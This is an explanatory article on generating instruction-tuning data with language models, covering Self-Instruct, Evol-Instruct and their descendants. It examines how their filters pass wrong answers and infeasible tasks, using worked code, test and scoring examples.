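# Self-Instruct and Evol-Instruct: generating instruction data with language models, and checking the answers

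## What instruction tuning is and what it means to check an answer

Self-Instruct and Evol-Instruct are methods for producing the data that trains a language model to follow instructions. In both, a language model writes the tasks and then the answers. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) started from 175 tasks written by people and had a model write tens of thousands more. *WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, in which a model rewrites existing tasks into harder or rarer ones. As first published, neither method tests whether the answers are right, by running them or in any other way.

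In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of its training, a large language model learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it, using an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting model continues whatever text it is given. It may well follow a question with more questions, because a web page could plausibly contain a list of them. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from doing what a user wants. When Wang and colleagues gave plain task descriptions to GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, it usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and ran on without stopping.

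Instruction tuning is further training of a pretrained model on instructions paired with responses, so that it does what a user asks. The dataset can be small. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts with human-written responses for this stage, then trained on human rankings of the model's outputs. Human raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model tuned this way to those of the untuned GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

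Each training example has an instruction, sometimes an input, and a response. In one example from the Self-Instruct data, the instruction is to find the length of a given word and its number of vowels, the input is "hello", and the response gives a length of 5 and 2 vowels. The input is optional because its content can sometimes go in the instruction instead. Wang and colleagues point out that "write an essay about school safety" can be an instruction by itself, or "school safety" can be the input to an instruction to write an essay on the following topic.

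Training joins the instruction and the input into a prompt $P$ and adjusts the model to make the response tokens $r_1, r_2, \dots$ more probable. For a single example with a response of $|R|$ tokens, the usual loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{j=1}^{|R|} \log p\left(r_j \mid P, r_1, \dots, r_{j-1}\right)$$

The prompt's own tokens do not count towards the loss. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) questions that convention. Across five models and three datasets, the best weighting of prompt and response tokens beat it by about 6.5% on average. But under either weighting, nothing in the formula depends on whether the response is correct. If the response names the wrong capital city, training pushes the model towards that answer exactly as it would towards the right one.

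### Why models came to write the data

Pretraining text has historically cost developers almost nothing because they scrape it from the internet, as Kandpal and Raffel (2025), who think the writers should be paid, observe in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*. Instruction data costs more because somebody has to think of a request and then write a good reply to it. OpenAI hired 40 contractors for the work that Ouyang and colleagues describe. Costs have grown since then. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, ddkang estimated from 2024 figures that high-quality human data for this later stage of training costs more than the computing power.

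Instruction data written by people is expensive. Wang and colleagues argue that it also covers only a narrow range of what users want, because people asked to invent tasks mostly come up with ones that language researchers already study. *WizardLM* adds that human-written instructions tend to be easy or moderately difficult, because few annotators are experts and writing hard tasks takes mental effort that tires people.

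A model does not get tired, and it is very cheap to use. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) paid less than $500 for 52,000 examples, or under a cent each. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu, 2025) lists costs for a simpler job, labelling 3,000 film-review sentences as positive or negative. Human work cost $221 to $300, while examples from GPT-3 cost $14.37. But in the same comparison, a classifier trained on the 3,000 human-labelled sentences reached 88% accuracy, while one trained on 6,000 examples from GPT-3 reached 76%.

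A model-written example can be less useful than a human-written one and still be better value for money. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing the two at equal budgets instead of equal numbers of examples, with human data priced at about $1.30 per example and synthetic data at one to two cents. Synthetic data did at least as well on helpfulness at every budget where both were trained. Human data caught up on helpfulness only with roughly a hundred times the spending, and it never caught up on summarization. The study used preference data (pairs of responses with one marked as better), so the result applies only loosely to instruction writing, but the wide price gap helps explain why people accepted some noise.

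Which model writes the data matters a good deal. In the original Self-Instruct experiment, Wang and colleagues used GPT-3 to write the instructions, inputs and responses, which cost about $600, and then tuned GPT-3 itself on this data. They call this distilling a model's knowledge to itself. The process adds very little outside information, so the model presumably learns few new facts and mostly gains the habit of treating a request as something to carry out.

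Alpaca reused the same 175 starting tasks but took its data from a teacher, a model stronger than, or different from, the one being trained. The teacher was text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model already tuned to follow instructions, and the student was LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta. In a blind comparison by five of Alpaca's authors, the student won 90 times and the teacher 89. *WizardLM* also used LLaMA 7B as the student, with ChatGPT as the teacher. OpenAI's terms forbade using its outputs to develop competing models, which is one reason Taori and colleagues limited Alpaca to academic research.

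Wang and colleagues kept GPT-3's instructions and inputs but had a teacher model, text-davinci-003, write new responses. GPT-3 tuned on this data did 10% better than GPT-3 tuned on its own responses. Better answers to the same tasks made a better model, which is the basic reason to check answers. The result is also a reason for caution when comparing studies, since a filter that improves a weak model's data may help much less when the answers come from a strong teacher.

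### Checking an answer by running it

Execution-based verification means accepting or rejecting an example by running a program and looking at the result. Programming tasks show most clearly how it works. HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, includes a request for a function that takes a list of whole numbers and returns the sum of the odd ones that sit in even positions. Suppose a model replies with this:

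```python
def solution(lst):
    # go through every second element, keep the odd ones, add them up
    return sum(lst[i] for i in range(len(lst)) if i % 2 == 1 and lst[i] % 2 == 1)
```

It runs without an error, the comment is sensible, and a person skimming a few hundred such answers would very likely let it through. It is wrong. Python counts positions from zero, so the even positions hold the first, third and fifth elements, and this function picks out the second and fourth. A unit test, which is a short piece of code that calls the function on a chosen input and compares the result with the known correct one, exposes the mistake:

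```python
assert solution([5, 8, 7, 1]) == 12
```

The even positions hold 5 and 7, which add up to 12. The function above uses 8 and 1 instead, drops the 8 because it is even, and returns 1. The test fails, so the example is discarded.

The correct function differs from the wrong one by a single character (`i % 2 == 0` in place of `i % 2 == 1`), so the wrong version would get a nearly perfect score on any measure of resemblance to a reference answer. Researchers had mostly graded generated code this way, often with BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences borrowed from machine translation. Chen and colleagues plotted BLEU scores for correct and incorrect solutions to four HumanEval problems and found that the two groups overlapped heavily. Running the code avoids this problem but takes some engineering. A generated program might delete files or open network connections, so Chen and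 colleagues ran everything in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine.

A test covers only the inputs it includes. On the list [3, 3], for example, the right and wrong functions both return 3. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) found that adding more tests to HumanEval lowered almost every model's score.

Those scores are usually given as pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem passes all its tests. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues draw $n$ attempts per problem, count the number $c$ that pass, and average the following over all problems:

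$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ are all failures. For $k = 1$ the expression reduces to $c/n$, so pass@1 is the share of problems that a single attempt solves. Some studies, including *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), estimate it from one attempt per problem, with the randomness in the model's output switched off.

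HumanEval was built to measure Codex, which solved 28.8% of the problems on the first attempt and 70.2% when it had a hundred attempts at each. This gap matters for making training data because a model can often produce a correct answer that it does not produce first, and a good test will identify it. On the odd-numbers problem above, for example, about one attempt in six was right.

### What a program can check, and what it cannot

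Code is the easiest kind of answer to check automatically. Some mathematics can be checked this way too. A program can compare a final number with a known one, and a proof checker can verify a proof written in a formal language, but neither can check an argument written in ordinary prose.

A program can also check constraints on format. According to *SP^2DPO* (2026), the program in the benchmark IFEval checks for required or forbidden keywords, word count, letter case and valid JSON (a standard data format). *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, describes using that program to reward a model in training. Its sample request is for tips on managing stress during a pandemic, with at least three bullet points and fewer than 100 words. The program counts the bullets and the words and gives a reward of 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise, regardless of whether the advice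 is good.

Agents are models that carry out a series of steps in software. Their tasks often produce something a program can inspect, such as a table of figures. In *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026), the checking program independently recomputes the expected values and typically accepts a number only if it agrees to within one ten-thousandth. Free-form text has no values to recompute, so it is checked against a rubric, a list of written criteria, and must meet all of them.

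No program can show that an essay, a piece of personal advice or a condolence letter is good. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, attribute the spread of rubrics in training to this lack of an automatic check, which became obvious once such checks had proved effective in mathematics and code. A rubric makes the grounds for a judgement explicit, but a person or a model still has to judge the answer.

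### Faults in the answer and faults in the task

So far we have assumed that the task is sound and only the answer could be wrong. When a model generates the data from scratch, the task may be just as faulty as the answer, and it helps to distinguish three faults.

A *wrong answer* is a response that fails a sound task. For example, when asked for the capital of Tanzania, Alpaca named Dar es Salaam, the country's largest city, instead of Dodoma.

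An *inconsistent example* has parts that contradict each other, such as an instruction to translate a sentence from English into French and a supplied sentence that is already in French.

An *infeasible task* is one that no response can satisfy, because its conditions conflict or because something it needs is missing. "Give three odd whole numbers that add up to 10" is infeasible, since three odd numbers always have an odd sum.

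In real data, one example can have several faults at once. Wang and colleagues print some bad examples from their own dataset. One task asks which of six job candidates has the highest salary, but the input lists no salaries, only five numbers per candidate that record answers to interview questions. The input does not fit the instruction, and nobody could do the task as written. GPT-3 responded "Highest salary". Another task asks for a story in which each sentence uses a word picked at random from a given list, but no list is given. GPT-3 still wrote a readable story, about people whose food machine breaks down. A reader who saw only that response would not know that anything was wrong.

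A verifier, which decides whether to keep an example, normally checks the answer without checking whether the task itself is sound. If it tests every condition, it will reject all replies to the task about three odd numbers, and the record will look the same as for a very hard problem that the model keeps failing. If it only counts the numbers, it will accept 3, 3 and 4. If whoever wrote the test for the list function meant the second and fourth elements, the test will always reject correct solutions and accept the faulty one above.

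The generator is also unlikely to flag a faulty instruction. Ouyang and colleagues report that their tuned models still made simple mistakes, such as failing to detect false premises in an instruction. In *AM-Thinking-v1*, the word limit in the stress-advice request is followed by a passage about the Bitcoin whitepaper, which has no connection with stress or pandemics. The passage may be a deliberate distraction. The format checker would return the same verdict without it, because the checker receives only the response and a list of constraints to count.

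## How Self-Instruct makes tasks and answers from 175 examples

Self-Instruct begins with 175 seed tasks, which Wang and colleagues and their labmates at the University of Washington wrote themselves. Each seed task has an instruction and one worked instance, meaning an input (which may be empty) and the right output. Twenty-five of them are classification tasks, where the answer comes from a short list of labels. The other 150 ask for all sorts of things, such as a sorted list or an email turning down a job. The method then runs in a loop:

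```
pool = the 175 seed tasks
repeat until the pool is large enough:
    show the model 8 instructions from the pool
    let it continue the list with new instructions
    for each new instruction:
        ask the model whether it is a classification task
        if yes: the model writes the labels, then an input for each label
        if no:  the model writes an input, then the output
    apply the filters
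    add what is left to the pool
```

### Writing the instructions

An untuned GPT-3 follows requests poorly but continues patterns well, so Self-Instruct gives it an unfinished list of tasks instead of just asking for a new one. The prompt opens with "Come up with a series of tasks:", gives eight numbered instructions, and breaks off after "Task 9:", so the most natural continuation is a ninth task. GPT-3 keeps generating until it ends the output, reaches a length limit or gets to Task 16, so a single prompt can produce up to seven new instructions.

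Six of the eight instructions in each prompt come from the human-written seeds, and two come from earlier rounds of generation. Wang and colleagues include the two generated ones to make the results more varied. The six human ones presumably also keep the process from drifting, because a strange instruction from one round can only be a small part of a later prompt. The choice of seeds matters too, because GPT-3 is more likely to write programming tasks, for example, if the prompt includes some.

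### Writing the inputs and outputs

GPT-3 next decides whether each new instruction is a classification task. The prompt shows it 31 seed instructions, 12 of them classification tasks and 19 not, each labeled yes or no, followed by the new instruction. "Select the oldest person from the list" counts as classification, while "Find the four smallest perfect numbers" does not.

For tasks other than classification, GPT-3 works input-first. The prompt contains several complete tasks followed by the new instruction, and GPT-3 writes an input and then the output. The complete tasks show GPT-3 what an answer looks like and where it ends, but not all of them are correct. One asks for the country names in a paragraph about the James Bond novel *Dr. No*, and its answer includes "English", "British", "German" and "Chinese", which are not country names.

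The input-first approach caused problems with classification tasks. When the task was to detect grammar errors, GPT-3 usually wrote a grammatical sentence as the input, so nearly all the answers were the same. A model trained on such data could do well by always replying that the sentence is fine. For classification tasks, Wang and colleagues therefore used an output-first approach, in which GPT-3 lists the possible labels and then writes an input to match each one. A grammar task then gets at least one sentence that is supposed to contain an error.

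Generating the label first balances the labels at least partly, though Wang and colleagues still list balanced labels as a difficulty. But it also means that GPT-3 picks a label and then tries to write a sentence that fits it, instead of reading a sentence and judging it. If it sets out to write an ungrammatical sentence and produces "Neither of them was late", the dataset now has a grammatical sentence labeled "incorrect", and no later step checks the label against the sentence.

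GPT-3 writes all of this with the randomness in its output turned off, and whatever answer it gives to an input goes to the filters.

### What the filters can detect

The best-known filter keeps the pool from filling up with near-copies. A new instruction gets in only if its ROUGE-L overlap with every existing instruction is below 0.7. ROUGE-L measures how much wording two texts share, and researchers mostly use it to compare summaries. It depends on the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference $X$ of $m$ words and a candidate $Y$ of $n$ words, *ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy)* gives the formulas as

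$$R = \frac{\text{LCS}(X,Y)}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{\text{LCS}(X,Y)}{n}, \qquad F = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R\,P}{R+\beta^2 P}$$

Recall, $R$, is the share of the reference that appears in the candidate, and precision, $P$, is the share of the candidate that appears in the reference. $\beta$ sets how much recall counts relative to precision. When $\beta = 1$, the score $F$ simplifies to $2 \times \text{LCS}/(m+n)$.

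Take the seed instruction "Select the oldest person from the list", and suppose GPT-3 proposes "Select the youngest person from the list". Each has seven words. They share six in the same order (select, the, person, from, the, list), so

$$F = \frac{2 \times 6}{7 + 7} \approx 0.86$$

This is above 0.7, so the filter rejects the new instruction, even though the right answer would be a different person. If GPT-3 instead proposes "Who in this group was born first?", the filter accepts it because it shares no words with the seed ($F = 0$), although it is the same task. For two seven-word instructions, the filter allows four shared words (0.57) but not five (0.71).

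Wang and colleagues describe three other rules, and none of them tests whether an answer is right.

| Filter | What it can detect | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L overlap of 0.7 or more with an existing instruction | Instructions that repeat earlier wording | The same task in different words |
| Certain words in the instruction, such as "images", "pictures" or "graphs" | Tasks that need something a text model cannot handle | Tasks that are impossible for any other reason |
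| An instance identical to another one | Repeats | Anything that occurs once |
| The same input with different outputs | Answers that contradict each other | A wrong answer that GPT-3 gives only once |

The keyword rule catches some infeasible tasks, but only by their vocabulary. The rule about conflicting outputs comes closest to checking an answer. It works only if GPT-3 writes the same input twice, and the final dataset has on average fewer than two instances per instruction. It can also remove good data, because two different poems on the same subject can both be valid answers. If GPT-3 had written that "hello" has six letters, the example would have passed all four filters.

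### What training on the data did

The process, run on GPT-3, produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 instances. About 11,600 of the instructions were for classification tasks. Most of the texts were short, and outputs averaged 19 words. When one of the team checked a sample, only a little over half of the examples were valid in every part. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on the whole set anyway, in two passes that cost $338. They varied the layout of the prompts, for instance by including or omitting "Task:" at the start, so that the model would not depend on one format.

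Self-Instruct tested the resulting model on 119 tasks it had not seen before, with 100 instances of each. The tasks came from Super-NaturalInstructions, or SuperNI, a large collection of language-processing tasks with written instructions. The score is again ROUGE-L, which here measures the overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer on a scale up to 100, so a score of 40 does not mean that 40% of the answers were right.

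Most SuperNI tasks are mainly of interest to researchers, so the team also wrote 252 new instructions that users might give, on topics such as email, social media and programming. Two of the instruction writers graded the answers on a four-level scale, without knowing which model had produced each one. The top grade was for a valid and satisfying answer, and the second allowed minor errors. The two graders agreed well on whether an answer reached the top two grades (a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

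| Model | SuperNI score | Top grade, out of 252 | Top two grades, out of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, untuned | 6.8 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0 data | 37.9 | 44 | 75 |
| GPT-3 tuned on SuperNI data | 49.5 | 74 | 104 |
| GPT-3 tuned on Self-Instruct data | 39.9 | 112 | 161 |
| GPT-3 tuned on Self-Instruct and SuperNI data | 51.6 | 83 | 137 |
| InstructGPT-001 | 40.8 | 128 | 173 |

T0 data is another collection that people assembled from existing research datasets. InstructGPT-001 is an early OpenAI model tuned on human demonstrations. Self-Instruct used almost no human-written data and scored within a point of InstructGPT-001 on SuperNI and within five percentage points of it on the user-style requests.

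Much of the rise in ROUGE-L from 6.8 to 39.9 probably comes from the model learning when to stop. Untuned GPT-3 rambles, and rambling lowers the ROUGE-L score even when the output contains the right answer. As more data was added, the improvement on SuperNI levelled off after only some hundreds of instructions, which fits this explanation.

The table also shows that the effect of adding SuperNI data to the Self-Instruct data depends on the test. The SuperNI score rose by almost 12 points, but the number of user-style requests that the model handled acceptably fell from 161 to 137.

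### More data or better answers

Wang and colleagues tested whether more generated data would help by training GPT-3 on smaller portions of the set and grading its responses to the 252 requests. GPT-3 earned the top grade on 31.0% of them when trained on only the 175 seed tasks, and on 44.4% when trained on the full dataset. It improved little beyond about 16,000 instructions. Since untuned GPT-3 never earned the top grade, the 175 tasks written by people account for about 70% of the total gain, and the tens of thousands written by GPT-3 account for the rest.

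At that point, replacing the answers improved GPT-3 much more than adding tasks did. GPT-3 earned the top grade on 54.4% of the requests when it was trained on answers rewritten by text-davinci-003 instead of its own. This was ten percentage points more than before, even though the training data still contained all the faulty instructions and inputs.

Some of the ten-point gain came from correct answers, but the experiment can't show how much. A stronger model's answers are likely to be better organised and more helpful as well as more often right, and the graders were looking for a satisfying answer. Filtering out the wrong answers and leaving the rest in GPT-3's own style might have gained less. Filtering would also have made the dataset smaller, whereas the rewriting kept all 82,439 instances, though the plateau suggests that losing even half of them would have made little difference.

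### Unnatural Instructions

At about the same time, Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2023) built a similar dataset, *Unnatural Instructions*, from only 15 examples. They took the examples from the SuperNI training data and split them into five sets of three. Each prompt contained one set, and the model wrote a fourth example. The model was text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had already tuned to follow instructions, so this was not a case of a model teaching itself to follow them.

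The method generates the task and its answer in separate steps. For the instruction and the input, the generator picks words with considerable randomness, for variety. For the output, it always picks the most probable next word, because Honovich and colleagues wanted accuracy. A constraints field lists the answers the task allows, such as "True" or "False", for the generator, and is removed from the data after the output is generated. The filters remove examples with a missing field, copies of the examples in the prompt, duplicates and empty outputs. They are even simpler than those of Self-Instruct, and they also cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

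This gave 68,478 examples. The model then rephrased the instructions, often in a more casual style, which expanded the set to 240,670. For example, a formal instruction to summarise an article might become a remark that a college roommate wants to know what the article means. The rephrased versions reuse the existing inputs and outputs, so they repeat any wrong answers.

Honovich and colleagues used the generated data to train T5, an 11-billion-parameter model from Google, and compared it with the same model trained on an equal number of human-made SuperNI examples. The model trained on human data did slightly better on SuperNI, scoring 54.0 against 51.9. On LMentry, a test of elementary language skills, the model trained on generated data scored 42.0 against 34.6, and 50.7 when the rephrased instructions were added. It did so even though only a little more than half of the generated examples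 were correct. The generated examples also cost far less, at an estimated two cents each against at least 50 cents for a human-made one.

Their results on data quantity differ from those of Wang and colleagues. Each doubling of the data raised scores by roughly the same amount, up to the 64,000 examples they tried. The two teams trained different models on data from different generators and measured different things, so the plateau at 16,000 examples probably doesn't apply generally.

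In their most useful experiment on checking answers, they trained T5 separately on sets of 2,000 examples from different generators and tested it on SuperNI tasks. T5 scored 48.7 when text-davinci-002 wrote everything, 44.2 when plain GPT-3 wrote the tasks and text-davinci-002 wrote the answers, and 4.1 when GPT-3 wrote the answers as well. The weaker model could write usable tasks but not usable answers.

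The prompts probably explain why this result differs from that of Self-Instruct, where GPT-3 wrote all the answers and the training worked. When Honovich and colleagues read GPT-3's answers, they found that many started correctly but then became repetitive or went off topic. Their answering prompt contained only the task and the word "Output:". In Self-Instruct, the prompt first shows several finished answers, and the software stops GPT-3 as soon as it starts another "Task:". So a dataset can be useless even when many of its answers contain the right content, and a check that only searched each output for the correct answer would have accepted these answers.

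### Alpaca and the move to a teacher

Taori and colleagues took this approach further with Alpaca by having a teacher model write both the tasks and the answers. This is distillation in the usual sense, where a small model learns to imitate a stronger one. The main safeguard against wrong answers was therefore the teacher's quality.

The Alpaca team also simplified the pipeline. Its generation code, released under the tatsu-lab account, puts three seed tasks with their inputs and outputs in each prompt and has the teacher continue the list up to about 20. Each request therefore produces a batch of finished examples, which is a large part of why the data was so cheap. The team dropped the sorting step and with it the output-first method, so the code does nothing specific to address label bias. The prompts draw only on the human-written seeds, not on earlier output.

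The filters in the code apply almost entirely to the instruction. They drop an instruction if it has fewer than four words or more than 150, if it starts with punctuation or a non-English character, or if its ROUGE-L overlap with an earlier instruction is above 0.7. They also drop it if it contains any of 18 words and phrases, including "file", "map", "music" and "go to". This list rejects some instructions that a text-only language model can answer, such as "How do I file a complaint?" and "What time should a toddler go to bed?", and lets through some that it can't, such as "Describe the attached photo".

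Another rule removes every instruction that starts with "Write a program". According to a comment in the code, the teacher tended to add these words to existing instructions, which left it unclear whether the answer should be a program or its result. The rule is a sensible way to avoid this ambiguity, but it also removes some of the tasks whose answers would have been easiest to check by running them.

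The code only separates the output from the rest of the text, so it would keep an example with nothing after "Output:".

Training Alpaca took three hours on eight graphics processors and cost less than $100. Taori and colleagues compared it with its teacher on the 252 requests from Self-Instruct and were surprised by the near-tie, though they cautioned that the test was limited in scale and variety. Alpaca reproduced its teacher's style, including a preference for short answers, but it lacked some of its teacher's knowledge and stated falsehoods more often. A comparison of overall impressions on everyday requests can easily miss these differences. Other researchers later used a judge model to prune the Alpaca data.

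### Where such data stands now

GPT-3, text-davinci-003 and LLaMA 7B are long out of date, and the scores above are of historical interest, but the recipe has lasted better. CAMEL-AI's *Self instruct data generation*, a guide to an open-source framework for building AI agents, describes a ready-made Self-Instruct pipeline with a choice of filters. The pipeline generates data with Qwen, an Alibaba model that already follows instructions, so in this respect it is closer to Alpaca than to the original.

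By 2025, model-written instructions had become one of several ingredients in post-training, which is all the training that comes after pretraining. *Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models* (Wang, 2025), by the Self-Instruct paper's first author, treats them as part of a shared pool of data that also includes human-made task collections, open datasets, and preference judgements from people and models. Training on such examples now often comes before or alongside training with automatic rewards, like the format checks in *AM-Thinking-v1*. Wang lists automated verification among the directions for future work.

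## How Evol-Instruct rewrites tasks to make them harder

Self-Instruct offers little control over how hard its tasks are, because each new task tends to resemble the ones in the prompt. Evol-Instruct raises the difficulty in small steps by rewriting tasks over several rounds. In *WizardLM*, ChatGPT did the rewriting, starting from Alpaca's 52,000 tasks.

### One round

In each round, the latest version of every instruction goes through the same steps:

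1. A program picks one of six operations at random, all equally likely.
2. ChatGPT rewrites the instruction, using the prompt for that operation.
3. ChatGPT answers the new instruction.
4. Four elimination rules decide whether the rewrite has failed.

Evol-Instruct adds each rewritten instruction that passes to the pool, along with its answer. When a rewrite fails, the method returns the original instruction to the pool unchanged and tries to rewrite it again in the next round.

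Five of the six operations are types of in-depth evolving, which rewrites a task into a harder version. The sixth is in-breadth evolving, which creates a new, rarer task in the same domain. *WizardLM* illustrates all six with the instruction "1+1=?".

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Add constraints | How to prove 1 + 1 = 2 in the Goldbach Conjecture? |
| Deepen | In what situation does 1+1 not equal to 2? |
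| Concretise | A question about how many fruits an apple and a banana make |
| Add reasoning steps | What is the value of x, if x^3 + 2x + 3 = 7? |
| Complicate the input | 1/(sqrt(2) + 4^2) = ? |
| Write a new, rarer task | What is the speed of light in a vacuum? |

The five in-depth prompts differ mainly in the line or two that names the operation. Each contains instructions to make the task "a bit harder" for systems like ChatGPT and to add no more than 10 to 20 words. The steps are small because the WizardLM team thought that a dataset full of extremely complex instructions would make the trained model generalise worse. One operation, complicating the input, adds material such as a table, a formula or code, and only its prompt includes worked examples. The in-breadth prompt is for writing a new task of similar length and difficulty to the old one.

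All six prompts also include the instruction that the new task "must be reasonable and must be understood and responded by humans". This instruction is the main protection against infeasible tasks, and it works only if ChatGPT follows it.

ChatGPT then receives only the new instruction as its prompt, without examples or a reference answer. Self-Instruct and *Unnatural Instructions* both took the most probable output as the answer. WizardLM samples only one answer at temperature 1, a fairly random setting, so a second sample might well differ.

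### Two rounds from "1+1=?"

The formula in the table has a single right answer, about 0.057. In the next round, ChatGPT complicates the input again, but the task becomes harder mainly because it no longer makes sense. The new input is a short Python script that picks a random whole number x from 1 to 10, and the task is to give the value of `1/(math.sqrt(x) + x^2)`. There are ten possible answers, and nobody can tell which is right without knowing x. Running the script would only produce an error, because Python writes powers as `**` and uses `^` for an operation on binary digits.

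The question about the speed of light also has a textbook answer, 299,792 kilometres per second. A further rewrite turns it into "How many times faster is light than sound in a vacuum?" Sound needs a material to travel through, so the new question has no answer. A third round might add a constraint, such as giving the result in scientific notation, and the longer task would keep the false premise.

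### What the elimination rules look at

Suppose ChatGPT replies that light is about 874,000 times faster than sound. That is the right ratio for air, and a hurried reader might accept it. On another attempt, suppose it replies, "Sorry, but sound cannot travel through a vacuum, so there is no ratio." The rules would treat the two replies as follows.

| Elimination rule | What it looks at | "About 874,000 times" | "Sorry, but sound cannot travel..." |
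|---|---|---|---|
| No information gain | The old and new instructions, which ChatGPT compares | Passes | Passes |
| Reply suggests difficulty | Whether the reply contains "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words | Passes | Fails |
| Empty reply | Whether the reply has only punctuation and very common words such as "the" | Passes | Passes |
| Leaked prompt words | Whether the new instruction contains phrases such as "given prompt" or "rewritten prompt" | Passes | Passes |

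The wrong answer goes into the training data and the right one does not.

A confident wrong answer passes because no rule compares the reply with the instruction. Two of the rules check only instructions, and the other two check only the wording of the reply. A wrong answer to a sound task would also pass, for example if ChatGPT did not square the 4 in the formula above and answered 0.185.

The "sorry" rule catches some infeasible tasks, since ChatGPT often apologises when a task lacks something needed to complete it. But the rule misses an infeasible task if ChatGPT answers as if nothing were missing, or if its reply is long or doesn't contain "sorry". It also rejects good short responses that contain the word for other reasons, such as a letter of apology.

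### The WizardLM run

The team ran four rounds on the 52,000 Alpaca instructions, producing 208,000 rewrites. Each rewrite took three requests to ChatGPT, presumably one to rewrite the instruction, one to answer it and one to compare it with the old one. The final pool held 250,000 instructions, including the originals, so about 198,000 rewrites were kept. Based on these rounded published figures, the four rules together filtered out only about one rewrite in twenty.

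The team trained on a random sample of 70,000 of the 250,000 examples to match the amount of data used for Vicuna, a rival model made by tuning LLaMA on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. ChatGPT wrote the answers in both datasets, so the main difference was whether people or a model had written the instructions.

The first version of *WizardLM* used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and had people compare its answers with those of Vicuna and ChatGPT. The raters preferred WizardLM's answers to Vicuna's. ChatGPT did better than WizardLM overall, but the raters preferred WizardLM on the hardest requests. It would be surprising if a small model were really better at these requests than ChatGPT, which wrote its training answers. Raters are also least able to tell whether an answer is right when the request is hard, so they probably gave a lot of weight to fluency and detail.

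The later conference version of *WizardLM* moved to a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA and included a stronger comparison with Alpaca. The team expanded Alpaca's data to 70,000 examples and replaced the original answers with ChatGPT's. WizardLM still did better, so its advantage didn't come only from a better teacher model. The harder instructions seem to have helped even though nobody had checked the answers.

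### WizardCoder: harder programming tasks

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WizardCoder*, adapted the method to programming. They started from about 20,000 examples in Code Alpaca, a programming counterpart to Alpaca, and had gpt-3.5-turbo rewrite the tasks and answer them. Their prompt has five operations:

- add a constraint, in about ten words
- replace a common requirement with a rarer, more specific one
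- add reasoning steps
- include a piece of faulty code as a misleading reference
- demand better use of time or memory, though not often

One Evol-Instruct example starts as a request for a database query that finds every item in the category "clothes". The first round excludes a brand, and the second adds a price range. The third also asks for only red or blue items, sorted by date and limited to ten. Evol-Instruct works well here because the task gets harder but still has a definite answer that a program could check against a small sample database.

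Other rewrites were less successful. The third version of a machine-learning task contains the words "in this new version of the task", although the trained model never receives an older version. WizardLM's rule against leaked prompt words would miss this because it searches only for particular phrases. In another example, a prompt meant to make the task harder instead changed it from a program for managing student records to one for managing a library.

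Luo and colleagues describe two checks. After each round, they trained a model on all the data so far and tested it on a separate set of problems, and they would stop evolving tasks if the score fell. They also searched the training data for tasks resembling the benchmark problems, asked GPT-4 whether each pair matched, and removed the matches. They describe no step that runs the generated answers, since the code run in the first check comes from the trained model. A falling score can show that a round of data did harm, but not which answers were wrong.

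Training on about 78,000 evolved examples still raised the HumanEval pass@1 of StarCoder, an open 15-billion-parameter code model, from 33.6% to 57.3%. For a 34-billion-parameter version of Meta's CodeLlama, the score rose from 53.7% to 71.5%.

Luo and colleagues trained a separate model on each round's data, with a similar number of examples per round, to test whether the gain came simply from more data.

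| Training data | Examples | HumanEval pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 20,000 | 45.7% |
| Round 1 | 18,800 | 56.1% |
| Round 2 | 19,700 | 53.0% |
| Round 3 | 19,300 | 54.3% |
| Round 4 | 19,000 | 51.2% |

When each round is used alone, the first accounts for the whole improvement, and the later ones do slightly worse. Combining rounds worked best, with the peak after three. Luo and colleagues credit the complexity of the tasks, but if that were the only cause, round 4 should have beaten round 1. Faults may accumulate as the tasks get longer. Part of the first jump may also have come from newer answers, since Code Alpaca's original ones probably came from an older OpenAI model.

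The choice of generator had a modest effect. StarCoder scored 62.2% in a single-attempt test when trained on tasks rewritten by GPT-4, 59.8% when GPT-3.5 rewrote them, and 55.5% when an open CodeLlama model did.

### WizardMath: scoring the problem and each step

*WizardMath* (2023), which shares authors with both earlier projects, criticises their training because the student can learn information that the teacher made up. It adds a second stage of training that uses two reward models, which are models trained to give a score.

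In the first stage, much as before, GPT-4 rewrote problems from the training sets of GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (harder, high-school-level problems). Three of the five rounds made the problems harder, and the other two made them easier. After removing duplicates and problems too similar to the test questions, the team had 418,000 problems. GPT-4 then wrote step-by-step solutions, which went straight into training.

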